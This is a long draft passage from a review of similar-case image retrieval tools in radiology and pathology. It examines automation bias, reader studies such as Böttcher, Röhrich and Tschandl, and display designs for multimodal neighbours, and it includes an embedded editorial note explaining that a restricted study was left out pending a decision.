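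Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 assisted readings and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. As in the Zurich skin study, the rate must have been higher among the readings where a harmful change was possible.

The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, and some would have crossed the threshold on a second reading without any advice. The experiment had no group that read the images twice unaided. But the final answers in these 38 readings were wrong by an average of 23.6 points, which suggests that many were more than small errors near the threshold.

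There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but under time pressure the errors were larger, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and participants relied more on the AI overall. There were too few harmful changes to conclude much about severity. If the pattern is real, it could be a particular problem for retrieval, because a pathologist with ten seconds may have time to read the neighbours' grades but not to compare the images.

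The 2026 analysis also estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI. Across all readings, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. This average seems reasonable, since the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 readings and further away in 234. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants therefore seem to have recognised some of the bad predictions, but bad predictions still influenced their answers.

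Part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30 could arise even if no one used the advice. A participant who estimates more accurately on a second look will move towards the truth, and so towards the AI's prediction whenever that prediction is nearly right. Moving towards a worse prediction is also not always harmful, as in the case of the fetus with a true age of 206 days.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more, so their confidence in an estimate did not necessarily mean they had reached it independently.

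Direct evidence is harder to find for prostate cancer, where one step in grade can change the treatment. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared an AI's prostate grades with the consensus of 11 pathologists, but none of them graded with the AI's help. The researchers describe automation bias in pathology as a risk that is not yet fully understood.

The tumour cell experiment resembles retrieval somewhat more than the mammography experiment does, because its display also included prototype images to explain the AI's reasoning. Rosbach and colleagues think these images may have increased trust in the AI. Every assisted reading included them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped participants discount bad predictions or made those predictions more persuasive.

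## Reader studies of complete retrieval systems

In studies of complete retrieval systems, clinicians run the search themselves. They mark part of a scan, open the results and interpret them. This is closer to ordinary work than the experiments on wrong advice, in which researchers chose what clinicians saw. Some of these studies also record how often clinicians use the tool when it is optional.

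Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested Similar Patient Search, a Siemens Healthineers product for lung CT, in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*. The radiologist marks one or more regions of a scan, and the software lists diseases from an archive of more than 800 cases, starting with the one whose images are most similar. Selecting a disease opens several matching scans and a reference text on its imaging signs, clinical features and pitfalls.

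Two radiology residents, in their third and fifth years of training, read scans from 28 patients. Eight had usual interstitial pneumonia, eight had hypersensitivity pneumonitis, eight had non-specific interstitial pneumonia (a third pattern of lung inflammation and scarring), and four had healthy lungs. The researchers split the patients into two sets of 14, and each resident read both sets twice. The residents could use books and websites throughout.

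| Session | Patients | Retrieval | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First set | Not available | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |
| B | Second set | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| C | First set, six weeks after session A | Mandatory | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| D | Second set again | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |

The paper's abstract compares 35.7% with 53.6%, but the figures come from different patients. Nobody read the second set without access to retrieval, so that set may have been easier. For the same reason, the table can't show that optional use works better than mandatory use. The only like-for-like comparison is between sessions A and C, in which the residents went from 10 correct diagnoses to 13.

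Even that small gain came entirely from one resident, who went from 5 correct diagnoses to 8. The other had 5 both times. The researchers tested such differences with McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where an answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For the resident who improved, they report a p-value of 0.375. With a net gain of three, the exact version of the test gives that value only if the resident corrected four mistakes and lost one correct answer:

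p = 2 × (1 + 5) ÷ 2⁵ = 12 ÷ 32 = 0.375

After using retrieval, this resident changed one of five correct diagnoses to an incorrect one. One case is too few to estimate a rate, and the resident might have changed that answer on a second reading even without retrieval. The other resident's total didn't change, either because no answers changed or because as many became correct as became incorrect.

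### When residents chose to search

When retrieval was optional, the residents used it for 18 of 28 readings in session B and 15 of 28 in session D. One resident's use rose from 6 readings to 7, and the other's fell from 12 to 8. The reported p-value of 0.125 for the second resident implies that this resident stopped using retrieval for four patients and did not start using it for any others.

The residents judged the results relevant to their decision in 21 of the 33 optional searches, but in only 11 of the 28 mandatory ones. This may be because, when searching was optional, they did it mainly when they were unsure. In the mandatory session, they also had to search with scans of healthy lungs, but the archive contained no healthy cases.

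However, relevance ratings are a poor guide to whether the retrieved cases were right. In a separate session, an experienced chest radiologist used the software for all 28 patients and judged it relevant for 27. The first result did not match the marked region in 8 of the 24 patients with lung disease, so the radiologist must have judged the software relevant for at least 7 of those 8. Later results or the reference text may have helped. The researchers also counted the software as relevant if it only raised the reader's confidence, which misleading cases can do too.

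Mandatory retrieval also changed how the residents spent their time. Between sessions A and C, the median time examining the patient's scan fell from 104 seconds to 54, while time on the software and other sources rose from 31 seconds to 81. They had seen the same scans six weeks earlier, which probably explains part of the fall. In the optional sessions, where they also saw the same scans twice, examination time fell less, from 88.5 seconds to 70. If retrieval does draw attention away from the patient's scan, clinicians may miss details that don't fit the retrieved cases.

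### Correct results that readers did not use

Böttcher and colleagues report that the software's first result was accurate in 45 of 61 searches, or nearly three quarters. They counted a result as accurate if the retrieved disease shared at least one visible pattern with the marked region, whether or not it was the patient's disease. The figure therefore doesn't show that the residents, who were right about half the time, ignored many correct diagnoses.

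For example, suppose a resident marks scarring caused by hypersensitivity pneumonitis and the first result is a case of usual interstitial pneumonia. That result can count as accurate, but a resident who adopted its diagnosis would be wrong.

The measure also becomes easier to satisfy as the marked area grows, because a large box, or several boxes, will usually contain more patterns and only one has to match. The resident who marked an average of 2.3 regions per patient had a match rate of 78%, compared with 70% for the resident who marked about one and 67% for the expert. This trend may mean that the software benefits from more input, as the researchers think, but the scoring rule would tend to produce it even if the search did not improve.

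A study by Choe and colleagues, published online in October 2021, gives a better idea of how many correct results go unused. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes how eight readers diagnosed 80 lung CT scans and read them again two weeks later with the three most similar cases. Their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. According to Böttcher and colleagues, the software matched the patient's type of disease 80% of the time. If that figure describes the first result, then even if every correct answer came from a reading with a correct first result, readers still gave a wrong diagnosis beside a correct first result in at least 19% of all readings:

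80% − 60.9% = 19.1%

As a group, these readers relied too little on the software, since they would have scored higher by copying it. But a reader who did not use a correct result was not necessarily careless. The reader may have compared the images and thought another disease fitted better, and could not have known that this search had worked. Reluctance to follow the software also protects readers when the retrieved cases are wrong. To judge whether readers were too cautious, one would need to know how often they rejected wrong results as well as correct ones.

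The 80% figure may also be too high for other hospitals. Choe and colleagues drew the 80 test scans from the same collection of 288 patients that supplied the retrieved cases. The collection covered only four diseases, so a patient with any other disease could not have had a correct match.

### Large and small gains from similar software

Two older studies of Similar Patient Search found much larger gains than Böttcher and colleagues did. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues had three medical students and three residents read 50 lung CT scans without the software and again two months later with it. In *AI co-pilot* (2023), Haubold and colleagues had five residents read 50 scans in the same way, three months apart. The table compares these results with those of Röhrich and colleagues, who tested the contextflow prototype. The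 accuracy figures for Haubold's residents are the ones Böttcher and colleagues cite.

| Study | Readers | Comparison | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell | 3 students | No reference sources | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell | 3 residents | No reference sources | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Haubold | 5 residents | No reference sources | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Böttcher, mandatory use | 2 residents | Usual reference sources | 35.7% | 46.4% |
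| Röhrich | 8 radiologists | Usual reference sources | 44.9% | 46.7% |

The gains were larger in studies where readers had nothing to consult in the unaided session than in those where they could use books and websites in both sessions. Pogarell and colleagues write that readers in their unaided session could only guess when they met an unfamiliar disease. In the second session, readers had similar images, a textbook entry for each disease, and filters for clinical features such as smoking or infection. Any of these could have helped, and a list of possible lung diseases might have helped the students even without pictures.

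Residents using versions of the same product were right 93% of the time in one study and 34% in another, so the software alone doesn't explain the results. Pogarell and colleagues chose patients whose diseases were represented in the software's archive, so no search could fail because the disease was missing. They also gave readers a short history of each patient and accepted an answer if any of up to three diagnoses was correct. Böttcher and colleagues gave no history and scored only the first diagnosis.

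Listing more diagnoses does not explain the gain that Pogarell and colleagues found. They also used a score that gave three points for a correct diagnosis listed alone, two if it was listed with one other, and one if it was listed with two others. The residents' average on this score still rose from 57% to 89% of the maximum. A more serious concern is that three of the six readers were among the paper's authors. They may have known what result the researchers hoped to find, and their department works with Siemens to add cases to the archive.

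The residents in Haubold's study read scans of complex lung diseases, many of them rare. Their average score almost doubled with retrieval, from 17.6 points to 32.0, but they still missed the correct diagnosis in about two thirds of those readings. They took 22% longer per case with the software, though the difference shrank to 7% in the second half of the cases as they became used to it.

Later work on CT categories of usual interstitial pneumonia also found that retrieved scans improved accuracy. These results are fairly consistent in direction, but the size of the improvement depends as much on the test, and on what readers could consult without retrieval, as on the software.

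### Why accuracy can seem to rise more than it did

Röhrich and colleagues give 34.7% and 42.2% as the overall accuracy without and with retrieval, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Both figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. The full counts, reconstructed here from the percentages, explain the discrepancy:

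| | Looked something up | Looked nothing up | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 33 of 95 correct (34.7%) | 64 of 121 correct (52.9%) | 97 of 216 correct (44.9%) |
| With retrieval | 65 of 154 correct (42.2%) | 35 of 60 correct (58.3%) | 100 of 214 correct (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by 7.5 points among readings with a lookup and by 5.4 points among those without one, but by only 1.8 points overall. This can happen when readings move from one group to the other. Radiologists tend to look things up when a scan is hard. Once a search took only a click or two, they probably also searched on moderately difficult scans. These were easier than the scans they had always looked up but harder than the ones they still read without a lookup, so moving them to the lookup group would raise average accuracy in both groups, even if no radiologist's answers improved.

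Most of the change came from the four attending radiologists, who had finished their training. They looked something up in 40 of 108 readings without retrieval and in 91 of 107 with it, and their accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.9%. The residents looked things up only slightly more often with retrieval, and their accuracy hardly changed. Retrieval evidently had a larger effect on how often experienced radiologists looked things up than on their accuracy. This may be because the prototype matched visible patterns, not diseases. Röhrich and colleagues suggest adding well-checked diagnoses to the archive.

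The effect on reading time is also hard to attribute to retrieval. The reported saving of 31.3% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the reader and for whether the reader looked something up. The unadjusted average fell by about 20%, from 279 seconds to 222. Time also fell from 186 seconds to 115 in readings where nobody looked anything up, which retrieval cannot have sped up directly. The scans that needed no lookup were probably easier in the second phase, and the radiologists had about a year's more experience.

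The second-to-last column of the table matters more for catching errors. With retrieval available, the radiologists looked nothing up in 60 readings, and 25 of those diagnoses were wrong. Optional retrieval is least able to catch these mistakes, because the radiologist saw no need to check. Mandatory retrieval would have shown the radiologist similar cases in all 25 readings, but also in the 35 where the diagnosis was already right and a misleading case could have done harm. Röhrich and colleagues let the radiologists choose whether to use retrieval, to stay close to normal practice, so their study can't show which effect would have been larger.

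### Skin images that raters stopped opening

The largest of these experiments found no benefit from retrieval. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, through a website designed mainly for phones and tablets. Each rater diagnosed batches of 28 magnified photographs of skin growths, choosing among seven categories. Raters diagnosed each photograph first alone and then again with one type of support.

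Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when raters saw the network's probability for each category, but did not improve when they saw a set of similar images. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no support. They could enlarge the small pictures to compare them properly, but enlarged few, and fewer as the experiment went on.

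In the Zurich skin study, which used similar photographs and the same number of categories, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Differences between the displays probably explain much of this. In Zurich, readers could follow the most common label among the nearest images. Tschandl and colleagues showed the four closest images from each of the seven categories, so every display had 28 images with the same mix of labels. Raters could learn nothing by counting labels, as with the four benign and four malignant masses in Muramatsu's experiments. They could benefit only by comparing the photograph with seven groups of small pictures, and few raters kept doing that.

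The network that picked these images also produced the probabilities, and its embedding placed each photograph closer to some categories than to others. This information could have helped, but the software showed four images from every category, so readers could not see which images were nearest overall. Tschandl and colleagues point out that a different form of retrieval might still be useful.

The success of the probabilities doesn't show that raters used them critically, either. Raters who saw the probabilities scored 77.0%, about what they would have averaged by copying the network's most likely diagnosis every time. The network alone had an average accuracy of 77.7% across categories, which is the fairest comparison because each batch contained the same number of photographs from every category.

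A second experiment tested what happened when the AI was wrong. For some photographs, the researchers rearranged the AI's probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked highest. Among 155 raters, there was a median gain of 9.5% with the genuine probabilities and a median loss of 6.3% with the false ones. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, did worse with the false probabilities. This is strong evidence that clinicians can follow false probabilities, but the researchers did not alter any retrieved images, so it doesn't show whether misleading images would have had the same effect.

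Raters may have shown no average gain because they hardly used the similar images, which would also have given the images little chance to mislead them. Or they may have used the images and lost about as many correct answers as they gained.

### What an average hides

As in the QuantX study, a rise in the average can conceal harmful changes, and most of these papers do not count them. In the study by Choe and colleagues, eight readers each read 80 scans, and the number of correct diagnoses rose from about 295 to 390 out of 640, a net gain of 95. The readers could have corrected 95 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 195 and made 100 new ones. AuntMinnie reproduces one example from the paper, in which all three retrieved cases had the patient's disease. Four readers changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and the other four were right both times. This example illustrates retrieval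 working as intended, but it can't show what readers do when the retrieved cases have a different disease.

The totals sometimes limit how many answers readers could have changed from correct to wrong, because that number can't exceed their final number of wrong answers. In the study by Pogarell and colleagues, the three residents together started with 91 correct answers and finished with 10 wrong ones, so they changed at most 10 of the 91, or 11%, from correct to wrong. The students started with only 45 correct answers and finished with 22 wrong ones, so they could have changed almost half.

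A full count of changed diagnoses is not enough unless researchers also record whether the retrieved cases were right. Suppose two groups of clinicians each make 1,000 diagnoses and are right 60% of the time on their own. In each group, the retrieved cases point to the correct disease in 800 readings and to a wrong one in 200. Group A follows the retrieved cases readily, correcting half of its mistakes when they are right and losing half of its correct answers when they are wrong. Group B is more careful, correcting 35% of its mistakes when the retrieved cases are right and losing 10% of its correct answers when they are wrong.

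| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected when the neighbours are right | 160 of 320 | 112 of 320 |
| Correct answers lost when the neighbours are wrong | 60 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 70% | 70% |

A study that reported only average accuracy at the first hospital would find no difference between the groups, and could not predict how they would differ at a hospital whose patients the archive represents poorly. If the neighbours there were right only half the time and the clinicians behaved as before, group A would correct 100 mistakes but change 150 correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy would fall to 55%. Group B would correct 70 mistakes and make 30 new ones, and its accuracy would rise to 64%.

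Of the studies of working systems described here, the Zurich skin study comes closest to providing the necessary counts. It lacks only the number of readings in which the reader was initially right and most of the neighbours pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Böttcher and colleagues report a p-value from which the direction of one resident's changes can be worked out, but their paper doesn't link the correct answer the resident lost to the cases the software retrieved. Röhrich and colleagues used a design that ruled out such counts.

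Several of the others could probably produce the counts from data they already have. Choe, Pogarell, Haubold and Tschandl and their colleagues all had the same people judge the same images with and without retrieval. They would need to match each pair of answers with the cases shown at the time. For systems in which the reader draws the search region, they would need saved results from each reader's search, since two readers who mark different parts of the same scan may see different retrieved cases.

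---

This note is for the editor and not for print. This section leaves out the orbital MRI study by Rumberger and colleagues, which the brief specified as its lead. The researcher noted that the nature.com copy was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere, and asked you to decide whether the copy supplied here may be used. I saw no decision, so I used nothing from it. If you clear it, the study can go at the start of the section. Supplement S5, on the three cases that fell to zero, was not obtained.

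## Showing neighbours from several modalities or views

A patient with a suspected brain tumour may have several MRI sequences (scans with different settings that bring out different tissues), a biopsy slide and a written report. Software can search an archive with each of these and show a separate list of neighbours for each modality, one fused list, or a map that places the patient among archived cases. These displays differ in whether they let a clinician notice that the scan and the slide point to different diagnoses.

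### Separate lists and a fused list

The simplest way to fuse two modalities is to join their embeddings end to end. The straight-line distance between two patients then becomes:

fused distance = √(MRI distance² + slide distance²)

Suppose an archive holds nine patients with brain tumours, each with an MRI scan and a tissue slide. The table gives invented distances between these patients and a new one.

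| Archived patient | Tumour grade | MRI distance | Slide distance | Fused distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | Low | 2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | High | 3 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | High | 9 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | High | 8 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 6 | Low | 9 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 7 | Low | 4 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 8 | Low | 5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 9 | Low | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |

A search with the MRI alone returns patients 1, 2 and 3, mostly low-grade cases, while a search with the slide alone returns patients 4, 5 and 6, mostly high-grade cases. Showing the lists side by side exposes this conflict and gives the radiologist and the pathologist a reason to look again.

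The fused search returns patients 7, 8 and 9, who all had low-grade tumours. They rank first because they are moderately similar on both the scan and the slide, though none is among the best matches for either. A clinician who sees only this list sees three matching labels and no sign of a conflict.

Separate lists also let clinicians give more weight to the better evidence. Pathologists generally grade a tumour by its most aggressive part, and some tumours that look harmless on MRI turn out to be high grade. Suppose the MRI list favours low grade at odds of 2 to 1 and the slide list favours high grade at odds of 6 to 1. If the grades were equally likely beforehand and the two searches make unrelated mistakes, the combined odds are 6 ÷ 2 = 3 to 1 for high grade. Counting the six labels would give a tie. If instead the scan looks aggressive and the slide looks low grade, the biopsy needle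 may have missed the worst part of the tumour.

Some newer models place images and text in a shared embedding, so a scan can retrieve a report directly. *MedHEB* (November 2026), a benchmark of medical embeddings, found that one model, Qwen3-VL-Embed-8B, was good at matching medical texts with each other but much worse at matching images across modalities. Models also differed in how well they handled data from unfamiliar sources. A fused list doesn't show which matches came from the weaker kind of comparison.

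However, separate lists take longer to read. Showing five neighbours for each of four MRI sequences and one slide gives 25 cases, and raters in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment enlarged few of the 28 small images they saw. A fused list is shorter, and it may contain better cases when neither modality is informative enough alone.

### When lists agree for the wrong reason

If the MRI and slide searches had returned the same three patients, the six labels would have come from only three diagnoses, and a wrong grade in one patient's record would have appeared in both lists. Searches can easily overlap like this when an archive stores several images per patient. *Representation of Lesion Similarity by Use of Multidimensional Scaling for Breast Masses* (Muramatsu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2013) describes a mammogram archive with 322 images of 201 masses. Searching such an archive separately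 with two views of a new mass could return ten images of only five or six masses.

Including a written report in the search can cause a less visible problem. Suppose a radiologist has written "probable low-grade glioma" (a type of brain tumour), and the software searches with both the scan and this report. The search will favour archived patients whose reports use the same words. These neighbours will seem to support the radiologist's diagnosis, but they were chosen partly because their reports matched it.

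*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PathSearch, a retrieval system for tissue slides. Training on 6,926 slides paired with their reports brought each slide's embedding close to that of its report. In tests on prostate samples, the first result had the correct label, benign or malignant, in 83.9% of searches from slide to slide and 99.8% of searches from report to report. Searching by report was probably more accurate because a pathology report usually states whether there is cancer, so matching two reports largely means matching two diagnoses that pathologists have already made.

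Reports had a much smaller advantage on a test set with seven types of lung, kidney and breast cancer, where the figures were 91.4% for slides and 92.4% for reports. When a report contains a wrong diagnosis, though, a better text search will be better at finding cases that match the mistake.

Searching with report text can also make test results look better than they are. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that helps radiologists write the summary of a report. When it searched with images and report text together, at least one of the top five cases shared a finding with the query in up to 97.5% of searches, substantially more than with images alone. But the findings came from CheXpert labels, which software extracts from report text, so a search that uses this text can match the same words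 that later determine whether a result counts as correct. A radiologist who is still drafting the report doesn't have that text yet.

*M3Retrieve* (2025), a benchmark for searches that combine images and text, has a different limitation. In one of its tasks, an image counts as relevant only if it comes from the same clinical case as the query, so an image of another patient with the same disease scores zero. A system could do well on this task by recognising details peculiar to one patient, which would not help a clinician whose patient is not in the archive.

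### Two views of the same breast mass

The most direct evidence on how readers respond to conflicting neighbours comes from the two-view mammogram study that Muramatsu and colleagues presented in 2013. Radiologists usually take two mammograms of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. The study used 98 masses visible on both views, 50 of them malignant. The software displayed five neighbours for each view and a map of how the archive's cases were distributed. Eleven physicians who routinely read mammograms and eleven radiological technologists trained to read them rated each mass before and after seeing this display. They had to look at the results for both views before giving the second rating.

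In both groups, the display was helpful for more masses than it was harmful. Neighbours usually helped when both views pointed to the right class. When the views disagreed, readers tended to follow the more suspicious one and raise their ratings, technologists more so than physicians.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how often each kind of mass produces misleading neighbours. Suppose 80% of views of cancers and 20% of views of benign masses have mostly malignant neighbours. A view with mostly malignant neighbours then multiplies the odds of cancer by 4, and one with mostly benign neighbours divides them by 4. If the two views are independent, conflicting neighbours leave the odds unchanged, so raising the rating is an error.

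But suppose benign masses rarely attract malignant neighbours, on only 5% of views, while cancers do so on 60%. The odds after a conflict are then:

change in odds of cancer = (0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 5

In this version, readers who follow the more suspicious view are right. The abstract doesn't give these rates, how far the ratings rose, or how many of the increases were on benign masses. It therefore shows a tendency, but not whether that tendency did more harm than good.

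Agreement between two mammogram views is less reassuring than agreement between a mammogram and a tissue slide, which show different properties of the tumour. A smooth cancer often looks smooth from both directions, so the lists retrieved for both views may consist of benign masses. The study also can't separate the map's influence from the neighbours', because readers saw both.

### Mammography and ultrasound side by side

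*Classification of breast lesions with multimodality computer-aided diagnosis* (Horsch, Giger and colleagues, 2006) tested a display with two different modalities, mammography and ultrasound. Five breast radiologists and five radiologists in specialist breast training judged 97 lesions with and without a workstation that analysed both types of image.

Ridley (2006), in *Multimodality breast CAD workstation improves diagnostic performance*, describes a workstation that showed similar images from separate mammography and ultrasound libraries, marked by colour. It also gave a separate probability of cancer for each modality and a chart showing where the lesion fell among known benign and malignant ones, so clinicians could see when the modalities conflicted. By contrast, the method in *Computer-aided diagnosis of lesions on multi-modality images of the breast* merges the results for both modalities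 into a single estimate.

With the workstation, the average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Readers recommended biopsy for 93% of cancers instead of 88%. The share of benign lesions they correctly left alone rose from 66% to 69%, which could be due to chance. Ridley also gives the average number of decisions that each reader changed. Multiplied by ten readers, the totals are roughly:

| | Changed to the right decision | Changed to the wrong decision |
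|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 25 | 6 |
| Benign solid lesions | 33 | 20 |

About 31% of these changes were harmful, similar to the share among the larger rating changes in Muramatsu's study of single mammogram images. Most of the harmful changes led to unnecessary biopsies. These changes involved 14 benign lesions, not just one or two confusing cases.

The risk of changing a correct decision on a cancer to a wrong one was much lower. A net gain of 1.9 cancers per reader and a rise of 5 percentage points imply that the test contained about 40 cancers. Each reader would have started with about 35 correct decisions and lost 0.6 of them on average, or less than 2%. Readers also corrected their decisions on roughly half of the cancers they had first missed.

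These results are encouraging, but like those of the QuantX study, they can't show how much the similar images contributed on their own. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their study whether the combined workstation was better than one for mammograms alone. The totals also don't separate lesions on which the modalities agreed from those on which they conflicted. Doctors had found all the lesions suspicious enough to take a biopsy or draw off fluid, so the figures may not apply to ordinary screening.

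Later work on breast images combined mammograms and ultrasound in a single search. *Similar image search of breast masses by combination of mammograms and ultrasound* (Takahashi, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2016) reports an average precision of 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the retrieved masses had the same class as the query. *Overview on subjective similarity of images for content-based medical image retrieval* (Muramatsu, 2018) gives precision above 0.8 for separate searches with mammograms and with ultrasound. Combining the two may therefore have added little, although the tests may not be comparable. These figures don't measure how readers used the retrieved images.

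### Finding a patient's place on a map

A map can show more of the archive than a list of five neighbours. If a patient's case lies on the border between benign and malignant cases, the clinician can see on the map that the result is uncertain, even when all five nearest cases are benign. A map can also show a single cancer in the middle of a benign group, which a short list might leave out.

To build one, Muramatsu, Nishimura and colleagues chose 27 breast masses, three from each of nine tissue types. Eight experts rated the similarity of all 351 possible pairs. A method called multidimensional scaling then looked for positions at which the distances between masses matched the ratings as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called stress:

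stress = √[Σ(d − m)² ÷ Σm²]

Here d is how different the experts judged two masses to be, m is the distance between them on the map, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. A perfect map has a stress of 0. The stress was 11.8% with two dimensions and 7.2% with four.

A flat map usually distorts some distances between cases. Three cases that all differ from one another by the same amount can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth that differs from each of them by that amount can't be placed correctly. At least one distance will be wrong, and a clinician can't see from the map which ones are. The researchers' published map shows only two of the four dimensions in their more accurate version.

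Even an accurate map can place a cancer among benign masses. This map placed two of the three mucinous carcinomas, cancers that often have a smooth outline, very close to the benign masses because the experts thought they looked alike. A radiologist with such a patient would see the new mass surrounded mainly by cysts and other benign masses. But if the map showed tissue types, any mucinous carcinomas nearby could serve as a warning. Muramatsu and colleagues suggest adding this information for similar reasons, after finding that the labels "benign" and "malignant" sometimes confused readers.

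The researchers predicted each mass's position from 13 measurements of the image, so that new masses could be placed without asking experts. The distances between predicted positions matched the experts' similarity ratings well, with a correlation of −0.87 (negative because similar masses lie close together). The researchers fitted the predictions to the same 27 masses, so the match would probably be weaker for new patients.

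*VibE* (2025), which describes a visual tool for finding errors in image-recognition models, also warns that flat maps don't match the original embeddings and that the embeddings may be biased. If an embedding groups scans by hospital, the map may show neat clusters that have little to do with disease.

An early test with radiologists was nonetheless promising. In *Database-Aided Diagnosis in Digital Mammography* (Sklansky, 2000), four radiologists each judged 100 small mammogram regions, containing either microcalcifications or normal tissue, with and without a map of proven cases. With the map, their combined unnecessary biopsy recommendations fell from 79 to 47 and their missed cancers from 38 to 22. All four improved on both counts, and the overall improvement was statistically significant for three.

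The radiologists may not have needed to compare any images, though. Muramatsu notes that the map also marked the area containing cases for which biopsy was recommended. They could have checked only whether the patient's case fell inside that area, which would make the map a form of AI advice. The totals also don't show whether radiologists changed any correct decisions because of the map.

### Search tools that combine images and text

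Tools that search scans, reports and medical articles together have existed for more than a decade. In Khresmoi, a European project that began in 2010, a radiologist marked an area on a CT or MRI scan and received scans with similar areas, along with their reports. *Visual Search in Radiology Archives and the Open-Access Medical Literature* (Markonis, Donner and colleagues, 2013) describes a version with 3,876 scans from Vienna's General Hospital. The software grouped the diagnoses of the top results and listed them in order. The radiologist could then extend the search to 1.7 million images from published articles.

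This extension could make a wrong diagnosis look better supported than it was. The software searched the articles using both the image and the diagnoses from the hospital search. If the neighbours from the hospital search pointed to the wrong disease, the article search would favour articles about that disease. A radiologist might take the articles as a second opinion, although the first search had largely determined which articles the second would find.

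Other tools let the user or the AI steer the results in the same way. In the visual browser by Sotomayor and colleagues, which displays neighbours as a network of linked images, users can filter the results by diagnosis, but this removes neighbours that might have contradicted it. *Medical Image Retrieval for Augmenting Diagnostic Radiology* (Mbilinyi, 2023) proposes one search that takes the AI's disease predictions into account and another that follows the radiologist's written description. The second is meant to help confirm or rule out a first diagnosis. Searching again with a description of the main alternative could help the radiologist rule it out.

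A fused search may also rely on one source far more than users realise. Shangri-La, a tool from the same line of research as Khresmoi, searches medical articles using a patient description and one or more images. Seco de Herrera, Schaer and Müller (2016), in *Shangri–La*, tested it on 35 patient cases using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant articles near the top of the list. The score was 0.179 with text alone, 0.034 with images alone and 0.190 with both. The software used a rule to decide when images would help, and left them out for 60% of the cases. A clinician who uploaded a scan might assume that the articles matched it when the software had used only the text.

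Images scored low partly because the physicians who judged the articles seem to have relied mainly on the text, and because some relevant articles contained only graphs. The image methods in Shangri-La are also much older than today's embeddings, so the score is a poor guide to how well a new system would perform.

Developers of these tools have mostly measured the quality of the search results and asked users for their opinions. Radiologists tested Khresmoi's prototypes to give feedback for the next version. Sotomayor and colleagues surveyed 67 people, mostly health professionals, and 70% expected a visual browser to be useful in clinical care, but the question didn't cover diagnoses they had made with it. In *Integrating knowledge from case reports* (2026), five doctors and five medical students judged whether CRFinder, a newer tool that searches case reports by image and text, returned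 the results they wanted. A user with a wrong diagnosis in mind could be satisfied with results that support it.

In the PathSearch study, four pathologists' average diagnostic accuracy rose from 68% to 86% with the system's help, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.33 to 0.63. Since 14% of the final answers were wrong, at most 14 of every 68 initially correct answers, or about a fifth, can have become wrong. These results don't show what pathologists do when a slide and a report point to different diagnoses.

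No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested that. Researchers could choose patients whose scan and slide neighbours conflict, record each clinician's first diagnosis, and then show some clinicians separate lists and others a fused one. The scan's neighbours should be right for half of the patients and the slide's for the other half. The list pointing to the more worrying diagnosis should also be right half the time. Otherwise, clinicians who always trust the slide, or always choose the more worrying diagnosis, could appear good at catching errors.

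## Interface features meant to help clinicians catch errors

Separate lists of similar cases for a scan and a tissue slide can show a clinician that the two point to different diagnoses. Designers have tried or proposed other features to help clinicians catch errors. Some change which cases appear or when, and others show how far to trust the cases. Researchers have tested only a few of these features with clinicians.

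### The nearest case from every candidate diagnosis

An ordinary search can return five cases of the same wrong disease. If the software instead shows the nearest case of each disease the patient might have, the clinician will always see at least one alternative. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) reports that pathologists already look for alternatives this way. Those in the study wanted to see the most similar images from different diagnoses, to be sure they had not missed a diagnosis. Muramatsu's side-by-side displays of benign and malignant masses followed the same idea.

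*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested case-based decision support on people without medical training. Participants decided whether a chest X-ray was normal or showed pneumonia. Next to it they saw one normal X-ray and one with pneumonia, but no AI diagnosis. The "neutral" policy showed the most similar X-ray from each class. The "persuasive" policy showed the most similar X-ray from the class the AI had predicted and the least similar one from the other class.

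The researchers also compared two embeddings. One network had learned only from diagnoses. The other had also learned from 2,000 judgments in which laypeople said which of two X-rays looked more like a third. For each judgment, training added a penalty:

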